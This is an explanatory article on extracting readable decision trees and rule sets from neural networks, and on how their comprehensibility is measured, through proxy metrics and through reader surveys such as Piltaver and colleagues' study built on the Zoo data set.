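# Measuring how well people understand extracted decision trees, rule sets and decision tables

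## Extracted models and what it means to understand one

Model extraction, called rule extraction in the older literature, means building a readable model that imitates an unreadable one, known as a black box. The black box is usually a trained neural network, but it can also be a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case) or any other unreadable classifier. The readable model, called the extracted model or surrogate, is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a decision table.

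People make an extracted model so that somebody can understand it, but for a long time researchers paid little attention to whether readers do. Huysmans, Dejaeger, Mues and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, remarked that most research concentrated on making predictive models more accurate. Researchers who do study understanding either count parts of the model, such as the end points of a tree, or ask readers questions about the model and measure how quickly, correctly and confidently they answer.

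### From a network to a tree

Neural networks are hard to read directly, partly because of their size. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of numerical weights. The weights also interact, so the effect of one input feature can depend on the values of several others. The hidden units rarely match concepts that a specialist could name. A meaningful concept may be spread over many units, each of which also helps represent several other concepts.

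The reason to extract a tree from a network, rather than learn one directly from the data, is that the network predicts better on some problems. In *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, Löfström and Johansson (2005) describe extraction as an attempt to avoid having to choose between accuracy and readability. They note that extracted models often beat trees learned directly from the data, though not on every data set, and they found that the choice of format strongly affected the outcome.

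Suppose a lender uses a network to decide on loans from three yes-or-no features. The network refuses anyone with a past default. It approves everyone else who has a high income or a guarantor, and refuses the rest. Nobody can see this policy in the weights, and the task is to recover it.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described Trepan, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network. Other researchers were still extending it in 2021. Trepan feeds cases to the network and records the outputs without inspecting the weights, so it also works on other kinds of black box.

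Trepan first runs the network on every past applicant in the training data and labels each one with the network's decision. The labels don't depend on whether the applicant later repaid the loan. Trepan then searches for the question that best separates the applicants the network approves from those it refuses, and puts that question at the top of the tree. For the lender, this is the question about past defaults if all combinations of features are equally common. Each answer leads to a new node, where Trepan repeats the search.

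In ordinary tree building, each split leaves fewer cases for choosing the next one. Trepan therefore adds artificial applicants. At a node reached by the answers "no past default" and "income not high", it generates applicants who meet both conditions and draws their other features at random from the distributions in the training data. The network then labels each applicant. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial together, before the algorithm chose a split. The original version modelled each feature's distribution separately, so some artificial cases will have combinations of features that rarely occur in real applicants.

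A split can also combine several conditions. Trepan, for example, can test whether at least two of three conditions hold. Such splits result in fewer nodes, with more to read in each.

Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they turn to the next. Trepan instead expands whichever node promises the largest gain in agreement with the network. It scores each waiting node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

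where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the fraction of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. Say that 40% of applicants reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them. The score is 0.04. A second node that only 10% of applicants reach, with agreement on half of them, scores 0.05 and gets its split first. The name does not guarantee this particular rule: Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, outline a Trepan that orders the waiting nodes by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes at a node are.

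Growth stops in two ways. A node becomes a leaf, an end point that assigns a class, once the algorithm establishes with high confidence that nearly all cases there belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik set both the tolerance and the error probability to 0.05, and with those values Craven's formula requires about 52 cases, all with the same label. Growth also stops when the whole tree reaches a size limit set by the user. In the experiments the limit was 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a question), the size of a complete binary tree with four levels of questions. Because of this limit, the order of expansion matters, and the algorithm should add questions first where the tree and the network disagree most.

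### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the black box. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label. Written out for N test inputs, with s(x) for the output of the extracted model, b(x) for that of the black box and y for the true label:

- fidelity = (number of inputs with s(x) = b(x)) / N
- accuracy of the extracted model = (number of inputs with s(x) = y) / N

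Craven and Shavlik reported both for four data sets. They also trained C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm, directly on the data for comparison.

| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of Trepan tree | Fidelity of Trepan tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
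| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter row shows why a tree's accuracy and its agreement with the network cannot be substituted for each other. The tree is a decent classifier, only three points less accurate than the network, but it disagrees with the network on 14.3% of the cases, or about one in seven. Because the task has two classes, either the tree or the network is right whenever they disagree. It follows that only the network was right in roughly 8.7% of cases, and only the tree in roughly 5.7%.

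Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on what the copy is for. Confalonieri and colleagues hold that fidelity matters more for a surrogate, because it is meant to imitate the original model. An auditor would also put fidelity first, because the copy has to reproduce the original model's faults for the auditor to find them. If the lender's network wrongly turned down everyone from a certain district, a tree that approved the wrongly rejected applicants would score better on accuracy but hide the error.

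Fidelity also depends on the population of inputs over which it is measured. Craven discusses drawing the invented cases either evenly from all possible inputs or in line with how cases occur in practice. The second method makes the tree most faithful where most cases fall. The figures in the table come from held-out examples of the original data. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the figures don't show how well a small tree could copy a much larger network.

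None of this measures whether anyone can read the result. For example, the lender's tree could be cut down to a single test that refuses applicants with a past default and approves everyone else. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, this stump agrees with the network on seven of them, a fidelity of 87.5%. It is very easy to read, but wrong about every applicant who has no default, no high income and no guarantor. At the other extreme, a tree with thousands of leaves might copy a complicated network almost perfectly and be impossible for anyone to understand. Löfström and Johansson distinguish a transparent model, which people can inspect, from a comprehensible one. An extremely bushy tree is transparent, but they doubt that it is comprehensible.

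### One policy in four formats

The full lending policy fits into any of the usual formats. As a decision tree:

- Past default?
  - Yes: **refuse**
  - No: high income?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: guarantor?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**

As a rule set, whose rules the reader may take in any order, with a default answer for cases that no rule covers:

- If there is no past default and income is high, **approve**.
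- If there is no past default and there is a guarantor, **approve**.
- Otherwise, **refuse**.

As a rule list, which the reader must take from the top, because each line applies only if all earlier ones failed:

1. If there is a past default, **refuse**.
2. Else, if income is high, **approve**.
3. Else, if there is a guarantor, **approve**.
4. Else, **refuse**.

And as a decision table, where each column is a case and a dash means that the condition makes no difference there:

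| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | yes | no | no | no |
| High income | – | yes | no | no |
| Guarantor | – | – | yes | no |
| **Outcome** | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

This is a single-hit table, meaning each applicant fits exactly one column. Its four columns condense the eight needed to list every combination.

Suppose an applicant has no default, a modest income and a guarantor. In the tree, the reader answers three questions and reaches "approve". In the rule list, the first two rules don't apply and the third does. In the table, the reader works down the rows and eliminates columns. "No default" eliminates the first column, "income not high" eliminates the second, and the guarantor row selects the third. In the rule set, the reader can check the rules in any order and will find that the second applies.

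Suppose an applicant has a past default, a high income and a guarantor. With the tree, the list or the table, the reader only has to check the default to reach "refuse". With the rule set, the reader has to check both approval rules, because "refuse" applies only when every approval rule has failed. The advantage of the rule set is that each approval rule is true by itself. Someone who reads line 3 of the rule list, "if there is a guarantor, approve", without the lines before it will wrongly conclude that this applicant gets the loan.

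Mues, Huysmans and colleagues examined the same contrast in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (2004). They extracted five rules from a network trained on 3,123 loan records from a Benelux bank. All five rules ended in "bad applicant", with "good" as the default. They then converted the rules into a single-hit table, which had 192 columns when fully written out and 14 after they merged columns that differed only in irrelevant conditions. For one accepted applicant, a reader needed four of the seven inputs to use the table. With the rules, the reader would have had to find a failed condition in each of the five before accepting. Because the table took fewer steps, Mues and colleagues expected it to be faster and less prone to error, but they did not test this on readers in that work.

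The four versions of the lending policy give the same answer for every applicant, so they have the same fidelity to the network. If readers do better with one version, the reason must be its format or how well that format suits the question.

### Why the model alone does not settle it

Definitions of comprehensibility differ on what the reader should be able to do. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016) quotes one about the logic behind a prediction and another about how well people grasp the classifier. A loan officer explaining one refusal needs the first kind of understanding, while an auditor checking whether anyone with a past default can ever get a loan needs the second. The auditor will also read the same tree differently, starting from the outcomes and working back.

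In their influential paper *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list the user's available time and experience among the factors that might change what a good explanation looks like. A decision at a hospital bedside allows little time, while a scientist may spend days with a model. Expertise changes the units in which people take in information, which the paper calls cognitive chunks. For example, a clinician can treat autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, where a lay reader sees two separate items. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know. They present these ideas as hypotheses, but if the hypotheses are right, the same tree can be easy for one reader and hard for another.

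Prior knowledge can also lead readers to a wrong answer. Suppose the guarantor question in the extracted tree were reversed, so that the tree refused applicants with a guarantor. A reader who knows banking might answer "approve" from habit. In a reading test that answer is wrong because it doesn't follow the tree, even if it matches what the black box or a real bank would decide.

In psychology, cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can work with at one time. A reader halfway down a tree needs only the current question, while a reader of a long rule list has to remember which earlier lines failed. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person must process at once.

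They also sort evaluations into three levels, and each method of measuring comprehensibility has its place on one of them.

**Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users and their real task. For the lending model, loan officers would use the extracted tree to decide on actual applications, or auditors would use it to look for faults in the policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to also measure, as a baseline, how much a human-written explanation helps with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive to carry out.

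**Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people but a simplified task. Most reading tests are of this kind. In forward simulation, the reader is given a model and an input and must state the output, as with the two applicants above. In a counterfactual task, the reader is also given the output and must say what would change it. For example, an applicant refused for lacking both income and a guarantor needs only one of them, but neither would help an applicant with a past default. Researchers can also ask readers which of two explanations is better, but this records a preference and doesn't show whether readers can use the explanation they picked.

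**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a proxy metric computed from the model alone, usually the number of leaves or rules, without involving people. In *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014), Piltaver and colleagues explain that most algorithms measure a model's complexity because comprehensibility is ill-defined and subjective. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and instead counted the internal nodes and symbols in their trees. They argued from these counts that Trepan's trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones.

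Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of argument by proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the quantity that the proxy measures. Craven and Shavlik cited no such experiment. Their counts show that the trees were small, and it was a reasonable guess that small trees would be comprehensible. There is a similar gap between the two levels of evaluation that do involve people, since a reader who traces ten applicants through a tree without a mistake might still fail to notice that the lending policy is bad. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both gaps among the field's open problems, asking which proxies suit which applications and which simplified tasks keep the essence of the real one.

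## Counting leaves, depth, rules and conditions

The node and symbol counts that Craven and Shavlik relied on are two of about a dozen proxy metrics in use. A researcher can compute any of them quickly from the model, sometimes with the help of the data, and without recruiting participants. But different metrics sometimes give different answers about which of two models is simpler, and the lending policy is small enough to show why by hand.

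### Leaves, nodes and depth

The basic measurements of a tree are the number of leaves n, the number of internal nodes m (the questions), the depth d of each leaf (how many questions a reader answers on the way to it) and the branching factor b of each question (how many possible answers it has). The lending tree asks about past defaults first. The same policy also fits a tree that starts with the guarantor:

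- Guarantor?
  - Yes: past default?
    - Yes: **refuse**
    - No: **approve**
  - No: past default?
    - Yes: **refuse**
    - No: high income?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**

This version needs the question about past defaults in two places. To work out the average number of questions per applicant, suppose that 30% of applicants have a past default and 40% have no default and a high income. Another 10% have no default, a modest income and a guarantor. The last 20% have no default, a modest income and no guarantor.

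| Metric | Formula | Default first | Guarantor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | n | 4 | 5 |
| Internal nodes | m | 3 | 4 |
| All nodes | n + m | 7 | 9 |
| Maximum depth | largest d | 3 | 3 |
| Branching factor | b | 2 | 2 |
| Distinct features | number of different features in the questions | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of leaf depths | Σ d | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| Expected depth | Σ p × d, with p the share of cases that end at the leaf | 2.0 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

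The expected depth of the second tree is a range because it depends on how many of the high-income applicants also have a guarantor.

Maximum depth, branching factor and the number of features are identical for the two trees, so reporting only those three would make the trees look equally simple. The repeated question changes the leaf count, the node counts and the depth sums. In a binary tree m is always n − 1, so leaf and node counts rank binary trees in the same order. This no longer holds when trees can include questions with more than two answers. A tree with a single four-answer question has four leaves, like the lending tree, but all of them are at depth 1.

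Larger trees with the same number of leaves can differ much more in depth. A tree at Trepan's limit of 15 questions can be complete, with 16 leaves all at depth 4. It can also be a chain, in which one answer to each question leads straight to a leaf and the other leads to the next question. The chain also has 16 leaves, but its maximum depth is 15 and its leaf depths add up to 135, against 64 for the complete tree. Which tree is quicker to use depends on the cases. If half of the remaining cases reach a leaf at each question of the chain, the average case takes about two questions, half as many as in the complete tree.

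Expected depth captures this, but it can change even if the tree stays the same. A lender with many more defaulters among its applicants would get a lower expected depth for the same lending tree.

Node counts also don't reflect the extra reading that Trepan's combined tests require, such as "at least two of three". Confalonieri and colleagues list the number of symbols in the questions as a further measure, especially for these tests.

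### Weighted scores for trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* proposed two scores that give each leaf l a weight w(l):

- c1 = Σ w(l) × d(l), summed over all leaves
- c2 = Σ w(l) × (sum of b over the questions on the path to l)

With every weight set to 1, c1 is the sum of the leaf depths, which is 9 for the lending tree. For the same tree, c2 is 18, because each question on each path adds 2. In any binary tree c2 is twice c1, so the two scores can rank trees differently only if some questions have more than two answers.

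Suppose the lender merged income and guarantor into one question with three answers: high income, guarantor only, or neither. The tree would still have four leaves, now at depths 1, 2, 2 and 2, and c1 would fall from 9 to 7. But c2 would only fall from 18 to 17, because the merged question adds 3 to each path through it. The survey behind the paper used such trees. For example, its designers merged "aquatic" and "breathes" into one three-valued attribute of an animal.

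The weights are meant to reflect the tree's purpose. If each leaf's weight is its share of the cases, c1 is the expected depth. The paper also suggests weighting leaves by the importance of their class. An auditor interested only in refusals could give the approval leaves a weight of zero, which makes c1 equal to 4 for the lending tree (1 + 3) and 7 for the version that starts with the guarantor (2 + 2 + 3). These refinements are sensible, but in the survey the plain leaf count tracked readers' ratings more closely than either score.

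Confalonieri and colleagues combine two counts into one score for the complexity of a tree:

U(n, b) = α × n/k + (1 − α) × b/k²

Here n is the number of leaves, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and k is 5, a value they took from a regression on earlier survey results. They define b as the number of branches on the paths from the root to all the leaves, which can be counted in more than one way. If each branch counts once, b is 6 for the lending tree. If a branch counts once for every path that includes it, which is probably the most literal reading, b is 9, the sum of the leaf depths. If b means the branching factors added up along each path, as in c2, it is 18.

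With α at 0.5, the lending tree scores 0.52, 0.58 or 0.76, depending on how b is counted. The guarantor-first tree, which is larger, scores 0.74 when b is the sum of leaf depths. The way b is counted can therefore matter as much as the choice of tree, and values of U are comparable only when b is counted the same way.

Confalonieri and colleagues used the score to compare trees extracted by Trepan with trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. The Trepan trees scored 3.56 on heart-disease data and 2.89 on loan data, and the C4.5 trees scored 5.64 and 5.9. They recommend a measure like this for keeping automatically generated trees from growing too complex, but caution that it doesn't necessarily capture how well people understand a tree.

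### Rules and conditions

For rules, write R for the number of rules without the default and |r| for the number of conditions in rule r. The usual metrics are then:

- number of rules = R
- total conditions = Σ |r|
- conditions per rule = Σ |r| / R
- overlap of two rules = (number of cases that meet the conditions of both) / (number of all cases)
- distinct features = number of different features that appear in any rule

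The rule set for the lending policy has 2 rules with 2 conditions each, or 4 conditions in total. The rule list has 3 rules with 1 condition each, or 3 conditions in total. The rule set is therefore simpler by number of rules, but the rule list is simpler by conditions per rule and by total conditions.

The two approval rules in the rule set overlap on applicants who have no default, a high income and a guarantor. That is one of the eight possible combinations, or 12.5% of cases if all combinations are equally common. The leaves of a tree never overlap, and neither do the columns of a single-hit table. The overlap does no harm here because both rules approve. When overlapping rules disagree, the model needs a way to settle the conflict, and readers have to learn this extra step, which no count of conditions includes.

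It can also be unclear what counts as a single condition. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds networks from AND and OR units so that people can read rules directly from them. In one of its examples, a rule holds for objects with a weight between 0 and 0.1 or between 10 and 15. This might count as one condition on weight or as three comparisons. The networks also group several values of a category together, because treating each value separately would needlessly multiply the rules. Grouping lowers the rule count but makes each condition longer.

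*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) argues that numerical thresholds are harder to understand than conditions on a few named categories. One of the rules it examines, from a German credit data set, splits applicants at a credit amount of 10,841.5, and a reader cannot tell why that value was chosen. The usual metrics count this threshold the same as a condition on the status of a bank account, which has only four possible values. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and does not measure how well readers understand either kind of condition.

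### Why counts do not compare across formats

The rule list looks short because every line after the first depends on lines above it. With nothing left implicit, it becomes:

1. If there is a past default, **refuse**.
2. If there is no past default and income is high, **approve**.
3. If there is no past default, income is not high and there is a guarantor, **approve**.
4. If there is no past default, income is not high and there is no guarantor, **refuse**.

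The 3 written conditions have become 9. The four paths of the tree, whose depths add up to 9, contain the same conditions, as do the filled-in cells of the decision table. But someone who counts what is on the page gets 3 questions for the tree, 3 conditions for the list and 9 entries for the table.

The rule set hides its extra conditions in the default, which silently depends on all four of the conditions above it.

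*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* proposes a score that is meant to make such comparisons fair, named Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability, or CREP:

CREP = Σ (conditions of rule r) × (share of training cases that r covers)

The way to count a rule's conditions depends on the format. For a tree, the count includes the conditions on the path to the leaf. For a rule list, it includes the rule's own conditions and those of all the rules above it. For a rule set, it includes only the rule's own conditions, except for the default rule, whose count includes the conditions of every rule in the set.

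With the shares of applicants assumed earlier, the tree and the rule list both have a CREP of 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.0. For a tree like this one, CREP is the expected depth. In the rule set, the default covers the 50% of applicants the lender refuses and counts as 4 conditions, while the approval rules cover the other 50% and have 2 conditions each. The rule set's CREP is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0, if applicants who meet both approval rules are counted only once.

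| | Tree | Rule list | Rule set | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, rules or columns, with the default | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Conditions as written | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Conditions with nothing left implicit | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| CREP | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In the table, each column of the decision table counts as a rule. The rule set is the simplest of the four by number of rules but the most complex by CREP.

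CREP improves on counting what is written, but it assumes that people read all 4 conditions for every refusal. A reader who knows that an applicant has a past default needs only that one fact, because both approval rules require "no past default". A reader who always spots the quickest way to the answer needs one fact for applicants with a default, two for approved applicants, and at most three for the remaining applicants, who have neither a high income nor a guarantor. The average is at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9, slightly below the 2.0 for the tree. No formula can settle whether real readers come closer to 1.9 or to 3.0.

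The choice of metric also changes the ranking of published methods. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* compared five methods on ten data sets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a large collection of trees into a rule list, produced the fewest rules on many of the data sets but had a higher CREP than the other methods. Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, had a much lower CREP, although it tended to produce somewhat more rules.

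The paper counts this in CREP's favour because the rule lists from RuleCOSI+ also looked hard to interpret in two worked examples. In the example from a bank's marketing data, the rule for one class amounted to "none of the above". Two examples judged by the metric's designers are weak evidence, although the complaint about long rule lists is fair.

### Conditions that a path does not need

Depth can overstate how many conditions an outcome depends on. In the lending tree, the path for an applicant with no default, a modest income and a guarantor includes the income question, but an applicant with no default and a guarantor would get the loan at any income.

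*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) studies these redundant conditions by comparing each path with an abductive explanation, a set of conditions that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. A condition is redundant if the other conditions on the path still rule out every leaf with a different outcome, which a reader can check by hand.

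The same check finds a second redundant condition in the lending tree. The tree refuses an applicant with no default, a modest income and no guarantor, but "no default" is redundant because applicants with a modest income and no guarantor are refused whether or not they have defaulted. Without the redundant conditions, the four explanations have lengths 1, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 7, compared with 9 for the leaf depths. In the tree that starts with the guarantor, four of the five paths contain a redundant condition, and removing these conditions reduces the total from 12 to 8.

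Reordering the questions would not remove the problem. The two approval rules overlap, but a tree has to send each applicant to exactly one leaf, so it splits the overlap between leaves and adds a condition to separate them. Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundancy, and that a path can be arbitrarily longer than its explanation.

Making a tree as small as possible doesn't always remove redundant conditions from its paths. The lending tree has the fewest leaves possible for a policy that depends on three yes-or-no features, but two of its four paths are still longer than necessary. Izza and colleagues also report redundant conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, in trees optimised for size and in example trees from textbooks. Their algorithms for removing these conditions run in polynomial time and take negligible time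 in practice.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. This conclusion depends on that definition. Someone who uses the lending tree still has to answer the income question to reach the leaf, so the depth of 3 is the right number for that person. The shorter explanation matters to someone who has to justify the decision afterwards. In the example they give, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that are crucial for a diagnosis. Path length and explanation length are thus proxies for different tasks, so reporting one does not replace reporting the other.

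### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers still use counts as evidence that a model is interpretable. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) use an evolutionary algorithm to find rule sets that imitate a neural network. They count the total number of conditions, which they describe as a proxy for explainability. They tested the method on three medical data sets, dividing each into typical and extreme cases in three different ways.

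When the algorithm optimized only for accuracy, the average rule set had between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. When it also optimized for few conditions, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A rule set with two conditions is obviously easier to read than one with 39. Kodavanti and colleagues also compare their concise rule sets with ones evolved directly from the data. On one division of the heart-disease data, the averages were 6.5 and 7.8 conditions, and it is unclear whether a reader would notice so small a difference. Kodavanti and colleagues describe their rule sets as consistently smaller in this comparison, but the concise versions were smaller in only six of the nine cases.

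The count also leaves out much of what makes these rules hard. A condition counts as one even if it multiplies a feature by a coefficient, raises it to a power or compares it with another feature. If several rules apply to a patient, each gives a class and a coefficient, and the prediction is the class with the highest total. A reader would have to add up the coefficients to find it.

The gap between rule length and explanation length is even wider in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). The method splits a network's internal activity into separate features and describes each feature by a rule about the inputs that activate it strongly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The rules averaged 2.4 conditions across seven data sets, and Elhadri and colleagues infer that each rule is simple to understand.

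That may be true of each rule, but a prediction involves many of them. Predictions used an average of 3.3 active features on spam email data, 19 on credit data and 115 on forest cover data. If every active feature had a rule of average length, a reader would have to check roughly 10, 55 and 250 conditions respectively, along with the weights, to follow one prediction. Elhadri and colleagues report the number of active features next to the rule lengths and acknowledge that it limits interpretability.

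Averages can hide a wide spread, so a reader may be given a rule set much larger than the mean or median. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), the number of rules in one setting ranged from 1 to 74 at a sample size of 2,000. In another setting at the same sample size, the mean was 16 rules and the median 10, so some large rule sets pulled the mean up.

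The same paper extracts some rules as Python code and measures their size in lines of code and in tests. In one configuration, the median length of a complete set of rules was 81.5 lines, excluding blank lines and comments. Each "if" counts as one test, so a line joining several conditions scores the same as a line with only one.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) reports the average number of conditions per rule alongside fidelity for rules extracted from networks, and argues that such rules allow direct inspection of the decision logic. For its comparison with earlier methods on data from a gamma-ray telescope, it set the maximum rule depth to 2. The rules in that comparison are short partly because of this limit, so the fidelity they retain is more informative than their length.

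Kodavanti and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human memory and a 2019 evaluation of explanations by Lage and colleagues to support the claim that rules with fewer conditions are easier to read. Neither they nor Elhadri and colleagues report testing their own rules with readers.

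## Testing readers on decision trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey in which people answered timed questions about small decision trees. The survey had 98 questions, and 69 people answered at least some of them. The trees came directly from data, not from a neural network, but reading a finished tree is the same task either way.

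The group had already published two papers under the main title *Comprehensibility of classification trees* in 2014. One describes the survey's design, and the other describes a pilot with 18 students and teaching assistants. The survey measures comprehensibility indirectly, on the assumption that people answer questions about an easier tree faster and with fewer mistakes. According to the design paper, the group chose this method over simply showing people a tree and interviewing them about it, because interviews take a long time and a question about a tree may itself help the reader understand it.

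### One tree and six tasks

All the scored questions are about animals. The Zoo data set, a standard collection for machine-learning experiments, describes 101 animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes. Most of the features are yes-or-no, such as whether the animal has feathers. The survey's basic tree has seven leaves:

- Gives milk?
  - Yes: **mammal**
  - No: feathers?
    - Yes: **bird**
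    - No: fins?
      - Yes: **fish**
      - No: backbone?
        - Yes: aquatic?
          - Yes: **amphibian**
          - No: **reptile**
        - No: airborne?
          - Yes: **insect**
          - No: **mollusc**

In the classify task, the reader sees a tree next to a table with ten features of one animal and picks the animal's class from a menu. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. The tree classifies an animal as an amphibian if it has a backbone, lives in water, produces no milk and has no feathers or fins.

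The explain task is counterfactual. One question asks what would have to be true of a fish for the tree to classify it as an amphibian. The reader marks each of the ten features as "different", "unchanged" or "irrelevant". With the basic tree, fins must be different, while milk, feathers, backbone and aquatic must stay unchanged. The other five features are irrelevant.

In the validate task, the reader checks a statement against the tree, for example that reptiles are aquatic and have no feathers. The correct answer is "no", because the basic tree classifies aquatic animals with a backbone as amphibians. One of the five reptiles in the data does live in water, and the tree misclassifies it. A reader who answers "yes" because of that animal is wrong about the tree, even though the statement is true of the animal.

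In the discover task, readers look for a property that is rare within a class. The trees for this task show, at each node, how many animals from that class reach it. In one tree, 41 mammals reach a question about eggs, and 40 go to the "no" side and one to the "yes" side, so laying eggs is the rare property. Piltaver and colleagues included this task because people also read models to learn something new about the data.

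The last two tasks ask for opinions. In the rate task, readers judge a whole tree on a five-level scale with a written definition for each level. A tree is "very easy to comprehend" if the reader can use it after one reading, remember it easily and explain it to someone else without looking at it. It is "very difficult" if the reader can't use it without the picture and can explain it only when both people can see it. In the compare task, readers see two trees side by side and say which is more comprehensible and by how much.

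### Measures and controls

For the first four tasks, the survey recorded how long the reader took to answer, whether the answer was correct, and how difficult the reader rated the question. Each page at first showed only the instructions. When the reader clicked a start button, the tree appeared and a timer started. The timer stopped when the reader submitted an answer.

The correlation between answer times and difficulty ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across the pilot's four tasks and was also high in the main survey. Piltaver and colleagues take this as confirmation that time is a suitable measure. However, some of the correlation is built into the scale, because readers were partly rating their own speed. The pilot defined a "very easy" question as one the reader answered without any problems in under five seconds.

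The design paper and the 2016 article describe several precautions against misleading results. People do better on subjects they know, so every question used the same subject, which requires only elementary biology. Within each task, the wording, drawing style and order of features stayed the same.

Another problem is that people get faster with practice. In early trials, they took much longer over the first question than over later ones, so each task began with a worked example and a practice question on a different subject. Readers could not continue until they had answered the practice question correctly.

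The order of the questions within each task followed a Latin square. With three questions, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each question appears once in each position. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness on speed evenly over the questions, so they mostly do not affect comparisons within a task. The tasks always came in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so differences between tasks include some effect of practice. The opinion tasks came last so that beginners had used some trees before they judged any.

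Readers received no money. After each task, they saw a table that compared their performance with that of the best, average and worst readers. According to interviews held afterwards, the table turned the survey into a competition and motivated readers to be quick and correct.

Some people are much faster than others, so Piltaver and colleagues compared each reader's results across questions. For times and difficulty ratings, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the readers' differences between two questions by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. For correctness, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the readers who got exactly one of the two questions right. Each comparison changed one property by a single step and held the others as constant as the available trees allowed.

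Among 18 tests at the usual 5% level, about one will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects. To limit these false alarms, the survey used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the strictest threshold for the smallest. With 18 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

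### Results by task and by experience

The 69 respondents all worked or studied at a Slovenian research institute or a Croatian university. Of these, 52 finished the survey and 17 did only the classify task. Those who finished were 26 informatics students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computer scientists with little or no experience of decision trees. They spent about 29 minutes on the answers and another 26 on ratings.

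| Task | Questions | Readers | Mean time-to-answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The remaining 19 questions were 11 ratings and 8 comparisons.

Almost everyone in this group could easily classify one animal by tracing it through a small tree. Readers made many more mistakes when they had to work out what would change a classification or which property was rare. A test that uses only the classify task would therefore overestimate how well people understand a tree.

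Experience mattered most in the harder tasks. In the classify task, experts got 99% right with a median time of 13 seconds. Students took about two seconds longer and made about three times as many mistakes. The gap in accuracy was wider in the explain task, where experts got 96% right and students 83%, and in the discover task, where experts got 89% and students 64%. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could be biased.

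The overall score for the discover task implies that the seven other computer scientists got only about 60% right, no better than the students. This suggests that a degree in computing does not make up for a lack of practice with trees, though seven people are too few to be sure.

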